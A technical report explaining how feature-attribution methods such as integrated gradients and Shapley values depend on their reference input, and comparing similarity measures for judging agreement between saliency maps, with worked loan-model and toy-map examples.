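# Measuring agreement between saliency maps, and how the choice of baseline affects it

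## Saliency maps and the three things called a baseline

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each part of a model's input by its importance to one of the model's outputs. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and the map looks like a heat map. For a row of a table, the parts are columns such as age or income, and the map is a short list of numbers. Engineers use these maps to catch models that rely on the wrong thing, and a specialist may want one before trusting a model's diagnosis. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so researchers often measure the similarity between two maps that ought to match and treat a high value as a sign that the explanation is robust.

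How to interpret that similarity depends on how the maps were made. Most methods make a map by comparing the input with a reference, such as a black image or an average customer. Researchers call this reference the baseline, but they also use "baseline" for two other things in the same experiments.

### Two models to explain

A small image classifier might take a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit and return ten scores, one per digit. A saliency map for its "7" score is a grid of 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each map applies to one input and one output, so someone who wants to know why the same picture scored low for "1" needs a second map.

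A loan model makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose it has three features and scores applicants by the rule

$$f = 2\cdot\text{income} + 0.5\cdot\text{income}\cdot\text{years} - 3\cdot\text{debt},$$

with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars and "years" standing for years in the current job. An applicant with income 5, years 4 and debt 2 scores 10 + 10 − 6 = 14. No bank would use this rule, but the product of income and years makes it non-linear, and that is enough for the methods to come apart.

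Below, $f$ is the model output, $x$ the input, $x_i$ its $i$-th feature, $d$ the number of features, and $x'$ what $x$ is compared with.

### How the methods compute a score

The simplest map is the plain gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient for feature $i$ measures how fast the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Its formula does not use $x'$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to make saliency maps for an image classifier. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance, and treated the deep network as roughly linear near a given image. For colour images they took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest value across the three channels, so the values in their maps are unsigned. The loan applicant's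 gradients are 4 for income, 2.5 for years and −3 for debt, in points per unit of each feature.

A gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output depends only on $x$.

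Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Zero is therefore already a point of comparison, though the user never picks it. For this reason, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) classes the method as "fixed-reference". For the loan applicant, the scores are 20, 10 and −6, which sum to 24, but the model's output is 0 for an all-zero application and 14 for this one. The extra 10 comes from counting the income-years product twice, because each of the two slopes is computed with the other feature at its full value.

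Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at the end point with the average slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The score for feature $i$ is the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, multiplied by the change in the feature. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as $x'$ for image networks and an all-zero embedding vector for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). They advise choosing an $x'$ that contains no signal and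 for which the network's output is near zero.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. They found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the sum equals gradient times input when $x'$ is zero and the only point is the input itself.

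### Completeness

IG scores add up to the difference between two outputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ is the output at each point of the walk, then by the chain rule, the rate of change of $g$ is the sum, over features, of slope times distance. The integral of that rate from 0 to 1 equals both $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ and the sum of the IG scores. Completeness also gives programmers a way to check the numerical sum. If the sum of the scores differs much from $f(x) - f(x')$, the program needs more points.

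IG therefore divides up a difference in model scores, and that difference changes with $x'$. With an all-zero application as the baseline, the loan applicant's attributions are 15 for income, 5 for years in the job and −6 for debt, a total of 14. With an average applicant as the baseline (income 4, years 2, debt 1, and a model score of 9), they are 3.5, 4.5 and −3, a total of 5. The largest attribution moves from income to years in the job, although both are correct IG maps of the same prediction. Completeness also doesn't determine how the total is divided, because a curved path between the same two end points gives the same sum but generally different shares.

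### Averaging over many references

Expected gradients, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages IG over a whole distribution $D$ of comparison inputs, typically the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

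The program repeatedly draws a random $x'$ and a random point on the line from $x'$ to $x$, computes the term in brackets, and averages the results. Completeness still holds, except that the scores now sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over the comparison inputs. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states this for random baselines in general.

Let the distribution consist of two past loan applicants, one with income 2, years 4 and no debt, the other with income 6, years 0 and debt 2. They score 8 and 6, so the mean is 7 and the total to share out is also 7. The IG scores against the first are 12, 0 and −6; against the second, −3, 11 and 0. The average is 4.5, 5.5 and −3. (The average of the two applicants themselves is the income-4 applicant from before, who gave 3.5, 4.5 and −3. Averaging the inputs and averaging the maps are different operations.)

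The Shapley value reaches a similar kind of answer from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff of a coalition $S$ of features is a coalition value $v(S)$, the output when the model has only those features to go on:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

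$N$ is the set of all features, and $(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from the input and the rest from $x'$. If we start from $x'$ and switch the features to their input values one at a time in a random order, a feature's score is the average change in the output when we switch that feature.

With the same two past applicants, the coalition value is 7 when no features are present. Adding income alone raises it to 12, a gain of 5. If years is already present, adding income raises the value from 13 to 17, a gain of 4. Adding debt always lowers the value by 3, so its place in the order doesn't affect the other features' gains. Income's score is therefore the average of 5 and 4, or 4.5.

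Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so $v$ always involves a decision about how to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced the SHAP family of methods for estimating Shapley values, define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. They then simplify by assuming that the features are independent, which leads to the formula above. When features are correlated the two definitions can give different scores: the formula above happily combines a high income with the debts of a low earner, while the conditional version needs an estimate of which debts go with which incomes. For a linear model with independent features the Shapley score is just the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant term as the offset to which these scores add. For the sum to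 come out right the offset has to be the mean output.)

| Method | Compared with | Income | Years | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | 4 | 2.5 | −3 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | 20 | 10 | −6 | 24 |
| IG | all zeros | 15 | 5 | −6 | 14 |
| IG | average applicant | 3.5 | 4.5 | −3 | 5 |
| Expected gradients | two past applicants | 4.5 | 5.5 | −3 | 7 |
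| Shapley value | two past applicants | 4.5 | 5.5 | −3 | 7 |

The last two rows match only because the most complicated term in the toy model is a product of two features. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with input (1, 3) and a zero $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG attributes the whole output to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Exact Shapley values also require $v$ for all $2^d$ coalitions. The loan model has only 8, but 784 pixels give too many to evaluate, so software estimates the values from a random sample of coalitions.

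### Three meanings of "baseline"

In the formulas above, the baseline is $x'$. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives a typical definition, an uninformative reference input to which the model gives a near-zero score. From here on, we call this the **reference input**, and we call a set of reference inputs the **reference sample** when a method averages results over them. Users of SHAP software know the reference sample as background data. Lundberg and Lee's "base value" is instead an output, the mean prediction before any feature is known.

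Elsewhere in machine learning, a baseline is whatever a result has to beat. Erion and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper, for the all-zero image that IG starts from and for the ordinary model they compare with their own. In an agreement test, the thing to beat is the similarity that unrelated maps would show anyway, called the **chance level** in this report. It can be far from zero. Top-k overlap, for example, is the share of the k highest-scored features that two maps have in common. With three loan features and k = 1, two random rankings share their top feature a third of the time.

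The third meaning of "baseline" comes from deletion tests, which measure faithfulness, or how well a map describes what the model's output depends on. A tester removes the highest-scored features first and watches how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from an image with everything removed and restores the highest-scored pixels first. Both tests require something to fill in for the removed pixels, called the **replacement value**. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) defines a baseline as a function that takes an image and a list of pixels and returns the image with those pixels replaced. Its options include random noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, a local average or shuffle, and versions that keep only part of the image's frequency content.

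The three meanings are easy to confuse because one object can fill two of the roles. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses a blurred copy of the image as a reference input for IG, and later deletes pixels by blurring them. A paper that reports results "with a blurred baseline" may therefore have used blurring to compute the maps, to test them, or both. The 2020 paper's deletion tests also include a random ranking of pixels as a control, which serves the same purpose for a deletion curve as the chance level does for an agreement score.

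### What an agreement test can vary

An agreement test compares two saliency maps computed in ways that differ in one respect. The agreement score is the maps' similarity under a measure such as cosine similarity, or the average similarity over many such pairs. What the score is evidence for depends on what the tester changed.

| What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Reference input or sample | How far the map depends on what the input is compared with |
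| Random seed of the method | Whether the method made enough random draws for its result to settle |
| Method | Whether different definitions of importance pick out the same features |
| Trained model | Whether the explanation carries over to another model for the same task |
| Input | Whether the map carries over to a similar or slightly altered input |

Only some of these test stability, meaning how little a map changes when something that should not matter changes. The seed clearly should not matter. It is less clear whether the reference should, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference, so changing the reference can change the quantity being explained.

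A seed test makes sense only for methods that sample randomly. The plain gradient and IG from a fixed black image return the same map every time, so perfect agreement across seeds is guaranteed. If the seed also selects the reference sample, changing it changes the reference too. Changing the training seed is a different test because it produces a different model.

Comparisons across methods must account for units. The loan applicant's gradient for income is 4 points per ten thousand dollars, while the IG score is 15 points, so the two numbers need not match. Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement between methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, more than from differences in quality.

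When a test compares saliency maps from different models, the tester has to decide beforehand whether similar maps would count for or against the saliency method. Two classifiers trained on the same digits from different starting weights might reasonably produce similar maps, though they might also have learned different cues. If one classifier is untrained and has random weights, similar maps suggest that the method is responding mostly to the picture.

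## Choosing and computing a similarity score

Two saliency maps must have one number per feature, the same resolution and the same treatment of signs before their similarity can be scored. Converting maps to this form can change the score as much as the choice of similarity measure does.

### Preparing the maps

Two saliency maps can appear to agree or disagree depending on whether we rank features by signed score or by absolute size. The loan applicant's IG scores for income, years and debt were 15, 5 and −6 with the all-zero reference input, and 3.5, 4.5 and −3 with the average applicant. If we rank by signed score, debt comes last in both maps, and only income and years swap places. The Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, is then 0.5. If we rank by absolute size, the order is income, debt, years in the first map and years, income, debt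 in the second, and the correlation is −0.5.

Researchers mostly rank features by magnitude, ignoring sign, as in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023). That suits a reader who only wants to know which features mattered, but a loan officer who has to tell an applicant what counted against her needs the signs. The sign is less useful for image gradients. It shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, so a white digit on black and the same digit in black on white can get opposite signs.

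A colour pixel has three scores, one per channel, which the tester has to combine into one. Suppose they are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Their sum is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 1, and the largest absolute value is 0.5. For IG, completeness makes the signed sum the pixel's share of the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline. Plain gradients don't satisfy completeness, so their signed sum can't be read this way.

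Testers sometimes clip a map by capping its most extreme scores, for instance at the 99th percentile. This stops a few pixels from dominating the result, but it also creates ties. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, about 500 pixels would share the top value, so which of them counted as the top 100 would depend on how the software breaks ties. Top-k measures should therefore use the unclipped map.

Maps from different methods can differ in resolution. Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network, typically returns a grid of about 7 by 7 cells for such an image, while a gradient map has a score for every pixel. Stretching the coarse map to full size adds detail that the method never computed, so it's safer to average the fine map down to the coarse grid. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from canceling.

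Many testers also rescale each map. *FRInGe* (2026) divides each map by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) before measuring distances. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) converts each map to non-negative values that sum to 1. Min-max scaling, also common, makes each map run from 0 to 1. Only some measures give the same score after any of these rescalings.

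### Measures that use the values

Three made-up maps of five features will serve as test cases:

$$a=(10,3,2,1,0),\qquad b=(10,1,2,3,0),\qquad c=(4,3.9,3.8,3.7,0).$$

Map $b$ has the same top feature as $a$, with the same score, but reverses the order of the next three. Map $c$ ranks all five features in the same order as $a$, but its first four scores are nearly equal.

Cosine similarity treats two maps $u$ and $v$ as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

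$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If neither map has negative scores, it lies between 0 and 1. For $a$ and $b$, the products of matching scores add up to 110 and both sums of squares are 114, so the cosine is 110/114, or 0.965. The first feature contributes 100 of the 110, so reversing the next three barely lowers the cosine. If we clip both maps at 3, the cosine falls to 0.83.

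Multiplying a map by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. The maps (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) have opposite orders and a cosine of 0.71. Adding 10 to every score keeps the orders opposite but raises the cosine to 0.99. Min-max scaling a signed map also adds a constant. It turns (4, 0, −4) and (−4, 0, 4), whose cosine is −1, into (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.2.

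Pearson correlation removes the offset first. It is the cosine of the two maps after we subtract each map's own mean:

$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}.$$

*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) uses this formula to compare a model's heat maps of risky places with maps of where people looked. Schwarzschild and colleagues print a version that does not subtract the means in the denominator. Taken literally, that version would make the correlation of map $a$ with itself only 0.55. In both examples with opposite orders, the Pearson correlation is −1 before and after the offset. For $a$ and $b$, it is 0.94 before clipping at 3 and 0.41 after.

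Centring makes the score unstable when a map is almost flat. The maps (1.01, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.01) have a cosine above 0.999 but a Pearson correlation of −0.5, because subtracting the mean leaves only the differences within each map. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, show that a near-constant map's Pearson correlation can change sign depending on whether a small disturbance is added or subtracted. The correlation is undefined for a constant map because the formula divides by zero.

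L2 distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$, is the straight-line distance between two maps. It is 0 for identical maps, has no fixed maximum, and changes with both scale and offset. It is useful when the sizes of the values matter, for example when they are points on a credit score, but misleading when two methods use different units. If each map is divided by its L2 norm, the distance becomes $\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$ and contains the same information as the cosine. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the L2 distance can be small even when the top features have changed.

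### Measures that use the ranking

Spearman correlation replaces every score by its rank and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (R_i-R_i')^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_i'$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two maps and $d$ is the number of features. Between $a$ and $b$, two features move by two places each, so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho$ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

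Kendall correlation counts pairs of features. If the maps order $P$ pairs the same way and $Q$ pairs in opposite ways,

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Five features form ten pairs. Maps $a$ and $b$ order seven pairs the same way and three in opposite ways, so Kendall's tau is $(7 - 3)/10 = 0.4$. Krishna and colleagues report the share of pairs in the same order, here 0.7, as pairwise rank agreement. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice that share minus one.

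Spearman squares the rank differences, so it gives large changes in rank more weight, while Kendall counts every reversed pair equally. If two neighbours in a list of five swap places, Spearman is 0.9 and Kendall is 0.8. If the first and last items swap, Spearman is −0.6 and Kendall is −0.4. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to small reversals, and Spearman for overall trends.

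Both measures discard the sizes of the scores and weight the bottom of the ranking as heavily as the top. About a quarter of all pixel pairs lie entirely in the lower half of the ranking, while about one in ten thousand lies entirely in the top 1%. A rank correlation over all pixels therefore mostly reflects the order of low-ranked pixels that viewers tend to ignore.

Ties also cause problems. IG with a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because the pixel does not change along the path. If 627 of the 784 pixels in a digit image are black, about 64% of all pairs are ties, and the formula above gives a Kendall correlation of 0.36 between the map and itself. A corrected version called tau-b, the default in the scipy library, allows for ties and gives 1. For Spearman, the usual remedy is to give tied features the average of the ranks they would have occupied,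 as Schwarzschild and colleagues do.

### Measures that use only the top features

Top-k overlap is the share of the top $k$ features that two maps have in common, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement. It can rise and fall as $k$ increases. For $a$ and $b$ it is 1 at $k=1$, 1/2 at $k=2$, 2/3 at $k=3$ and 1 again at $k=4$. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports the overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features, which prevents a convenient choice of $k$ from determining the result.

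The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. For $a$ and $b$ at $k=2$, one of three distinct features is shared, so an overlap of 1/2 becomes a Jaccard index of 1/3. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) calls the index coarse and notes that a value of 0.5 requires changing at least a third of the words in a list. In image work the index is called intersection over union, as in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares a model's heat maps before and after its weights are stored at lower precision. A top-k overlap from one paper can be compared with an intersection over union from another only after conversion.

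Krishna and colleagues add stricter versions. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both maps. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position. Rank agreement can be zero even when the lists mostly overlap. For example, if the second top-5 list starts with a new feature and moves the first list's top four down one place, the lists share four features but none is in the same position.

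Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes account of order more gently. It computes the overlap at every depth, from the top feature alone to the whole list, and averages these overlaps with weights that shrink further down. Hwang and colleagues use the form

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d,\qquad p=1-\frac1d,$$

where $A_\ell$ is the top-$\ell$ overlap. For $a$ and $b$ the overlaps are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.88. That sounds high, but at full depth both lists contain every feature, so this version never gets near zero. Two exactly reversed rankings of five features still score 0.53. A simpler relative, average overlap, gives all depths the same weight; *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses it, up to a chosen depth, to capture changes of order that the Jaccard index misses.

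RBO can also compare lists that contain different items, which is often necessary with text. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input, often reports only a handful of words, so a word in one list may be missing from the other. Spearman and Kendall need an extra rule to assign the missing word a rank. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), which sums absolute differences in rank, adds a penalty of half the list's length for each missing word. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) chose RBO after a simulation with 50,000 reorderings of 50 features, in which RBO changed smoothly while the other measures returned zero for more than half of the reorderings.

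The three test maps get these scores:

| Measure | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $c$ | Stays the same if we |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.965 | 0.77 | multiply a map by a positive number |
| Pearson | 0.94 | 0.50 | multiply by a positive number or add a constant |
| L2 distance | 2.83 | 6.88 | add the same constant to both maps |
| Spearman | 0.6 | 1 | change scores without changing their order |
| Kendall | 0.4 | 1 | change scores without changing their order |
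| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 1 | keep the same two features on top |
| Jaccard, top 2 | 0.33 | 1 | keep the same two features on top |
| RBO | 0.88 | 1 | change scores without changing their order |

$b$ is closer to $a$ on every measure that uses the values, while $c$ is closer on every measure that uses order or membership. I don't think either group of measures is wrong. Someone who read $b$ instead of $a$ would learn which feature dominates but be wrong about which features come next. Reading $c$ would give them the right order but hide how dominant the first feature is, since it holds 63% of the total in $a$ and 26% in $c$.

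Schwarzschild and colleagues, who trained models to make two explanation methods agree, also show that Pearson and Spearman correlations can disagree. One pair of maps in their paper has a Pearson correlation of 1 but very different ranks. Another has a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 1, where the magnitudes match but the signs differ. They combine both correlations in their training objective.

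### Does a higher cosine mean a better match in ranking?

Wang and Kong connected the two groups of measures by proving that, under certain conditions, a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher Kendall correlation on average. They had a practical reason for this. Researchers who try to protect maps from tampering usually report Kendall correlation, but training can't optimise it directly because ranks change in jumps. Cosine similarity changes smoothly, so training can optimise it instead.

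Let $Y$ be a random map with positive scores, and let $X$ and $Z$ be two fixed maps without negative scores. Suppose a chain of steps leads from $X$ to $Z$. Each step either swaps two scores or multiplies one score by a number between 0 and 1, and no step raises the cosine with $Y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\tau(Z,Y)],$$

where the average runs over those random maps $Y$ that satisfy the cosine condition.

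The proof treats swaps and shrinks separately. Swapping two scores of $X$ lowers the cosine exactly when $X$ and $Y$ had that pair in the same order. The maps then disagree on the pair, and the pairs that involve features ranked in between cannot offset this disagreement, so a swap that lowers the cosine always lowers Kendall too. For shrinking, the result holds only on average. When a score drops just below its neighbour, only that pair changes order, and the fall in cosine makes it at least as likely as not that $Y$ had the pair in the old order. This step also assumes that either of any two scores of $Y$ is equally likely to be the larger, which is doubtful for photographs, where central pixels tend to matter more than corners.

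Even with only two features, Kendall can rise in a single case while cosine falls. Let $Y$ be (10, 11) and $X$ be (11, 10), and shrink the first score of $X$ to get $Z$ = (1, 10). The cosine with $Y$ falls from 0.995 to 0.80, as the theorem requires, while Kendall rises from −1 to 1. Most other choices of $Y$ that meet the cosine condition have the larger score first. Kendall falls for those choices, so its average falls too.

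So the test maps do not contradict the theorem, even though $b$ has the higher cosine with $a$ and the lower Kendall. The theorem concerns an average over possible $Y$, and $a$ is only one of them. It also requires a chain of swaps and shrinks, which cannot lead from $b$ to $c$ because $c$ has four scores above 3 and $b$ has only one. Scaling $c$ down first would remove that obstacle without changing either measure, but the claim would still concern an average. In their numerical searches, Wang and Kong found suitable chains for at least 80% of pairs with up to ten features. They expect chains to be easier to find with more features, but they did not check this for maps the size of an image.

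They then added a term to the training objective that rewards a high cosine between the IG maps of an image and a slightly altered copy. To test it, they attacked the trained models with small image changes designed to scramble the map without changing the predicted class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the term raised Kendall from 0.21 to 0.45 and top-100 overlap from 36% to 56% for a model that already had one form of protection. They report that the term improved both measures throughout, but their table shows gains in 15 of 18 comparisons and small losses in three. The link between cosine and the other two measures is therefore useful in training but not reliable in every case. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. In the same table, one earlier defence lowered top-100 overlap on MNIST from 32% to 30% compared with ordinary training, but raised Kendall from 0.10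 to 0.14.

The theorem gives a better reason to train on cosine than on plain distance. Wang and Kong show three altered maps that have the same L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) from an original but very different Kendall correlations with it. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), they later prove a lower limit on the cosine under small input changes, and cite its link to Kendall correlation as their reason for choosing it. This limit doesn't guarantee a minimum Kendall correlation for any one map.

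### When the pixels move a little

All the measures so far compare each feature only with the same feature in the other map. This suits tabular data, where columns such as income and debt mean different things. In an image, however, neighbouring pixels often show the same thing. If a highlighted edge shifts by one pixel, the two maps can lose most of their top-k overlap even though they look the same to a person.

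Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes maps look more fragile than they are. With the usual measures, they found, random changes to an image could appear as damaging as a deliberate attack on its map. Their alternative, which they call LENS, gives credit for near misses. Let $S$ and $T$ be the top-k pixels before and after the image changes, and let $N_w(T)$ be all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $T$. The measures are

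$$\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}.$$

The left-hand measure is the share of old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and the right-hand measure is the share of new top pixels that have an old one nearby. Before computing rank correlations, they replace each pixel's score with the average over its surrounding window. They also propose a variant that spreads the chosen pixels across the image, so that they can't all come from one small region.

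For one flower photograph under attack, the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 0.14. The two LENS scores were 0.37 and 0.25 with a one-pixel margin, and 0.62 and 0.40 with a two-pixel margin. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), plain overlap was near 40%, while the first LENS score was above 90% with a one-pixel margin.

The increase supports their view that many changes are local, but part of it is automatic. Each pixel lies in its own window, so a LENS score can never be lower than the plain overlap, and widening the margin can never lower it. On MNIST, Kamath and colleagues use the top 100 of 784 pixels. Two random sets of 100 pixels would score about 0.7 with a one-pixel margin and 0.13 without it. Real top pixels cluster, so this isn't an exact comparison for their experiment, but a LENS score of 0.9 is clearly weaker evidence of agreement than a plain overlap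 of 0.9.

Krishna and colleagues consider top-k measures meaningless on single pixels, so they instead apply them to superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. This works well if the patches match objects or parts, and a shift within a patch then doesn't lower the score.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from research on image quality, compares maps one small window at a time. As *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* gives it, the score is

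$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+C_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+C_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+C_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ stands for a mean, $\sigma^2$ for a variance, $\sigma_{uv}$ for the covariance and $C_1$ and $C_2$ for small constants that prevent division by zero. The usual practice, which *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) sets out, is to compute this in a sliding window and average the results. The maximum is 1, for identical maps.

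SSIM responds to local patterns but still compares the maps pixel by pixel inside each window, so it does not tolerate shifts the way LENS does. It also depends on scale. Doubling every score in a map lowers its SSIM with the original to about 0.64 when the constants are negligible, while cosine and the rank correlations stay at 1. When the scores are very small, the constants dominate the result. Common software sets $C_2$ to 0.0009 for images with values from 0 to 1, so two uncorrelated maps with means near zero and a standard deviation of 0.001 would score about 0.998. Testers therefore need to bring both maps to the same sensible range first and report how they did so.

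### Matching the measure to the use

*Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) observes that there is no generally accepted measure. The right choice depends on how people use the map.

| Use of the map | Measure that fits |
|---|---|
| Give a customer a short list of reasons | Top-k overlap with $k$ equal to the list's length; sign agreement if the list says what helped and what hurt |
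| Show a ranked list whose order matters | RBO or average overlap |
| Compare the full order of a few table columns | Kendall or Spearman |
| Use the scores as amounts, such as points on a credit score | L2 distance in the original units, for maps from one method |
| Compare the overall distribution of importance between methods | Cosine, or Pearson if an offset has no meaning |
| Show someone which part of an image matters | Top-k overlap on superpixels, LENS, or SSIM on maps with a common range |
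| Train a model to have steadier maps | Cosine, because it changes smoothly |

The 2022 paper recommends Spearman for explanations that show users a ranked subset of features. Spearman detects reversed orders and is unaffected by small changes in score that don't change the ranks. But when computed over all features, it also depends on those the user never sees, so a measure restricted to the displayed list seems a better fit.

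A single score may not show which property of two heat maps matches. Stefani and colleagues compared model maps with recordings of human gaze. For one type of network, the two covered almost the same area of the image, but their Pearson correlation was close to zero. A tester who needs to know both where the importance lies and how it is distributed must report a separate score for each.

Averaging over many pairs of maps can also mislead. The mean overlap is 0.9 if the two lists of ten features are identical for nine customers in ten and entirely different for the tenth, but it is also 0.9 if every customer's lists differ by one feature. Hwang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of pairs whose disagreement exceeds a threshold. A plot of all the individual scores would also work.

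## Finding the score that unrelated maps would get

Two unrelated maps can have a cosine similarity of 0.64, and common preparation steps can raise that above 0.9. A tester who reports a cosine of 0.80 therefore needs to know what unrelated maps would have scored after the same preparation. A short calculation gives this chance level in simple cases, but for real maps it's safer to measure it.

### Chance levels from a calculation

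Suppose that all $d$ scores in two maps $u$ and $v$ are independent draws from one distribution, and let $X$ be one such draw. Dividing the top and bottom of the cosine formula by $d$ turns its sums into averages:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i u_iv_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i v_i^2}}\;\approx\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]^2}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}.$$

With many features, each average comes close to its expected value. The expected product of two independent draws is the product of their expectations, so the numerator approaches $\mathbb{E}[X]^2$. Each of the two roots in the denominator approaches $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}$.

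| Scores drawn from | $\mathbb{E}[X]^2$ | $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute values of that Gaussian | 2/π | 1 | 0.64 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

When two maps are unrelated, the products of their signed scores are both positive and negative, so they cancel. Taking absolute values makes every product positive, which raises the chance level from 0 to 0.64.

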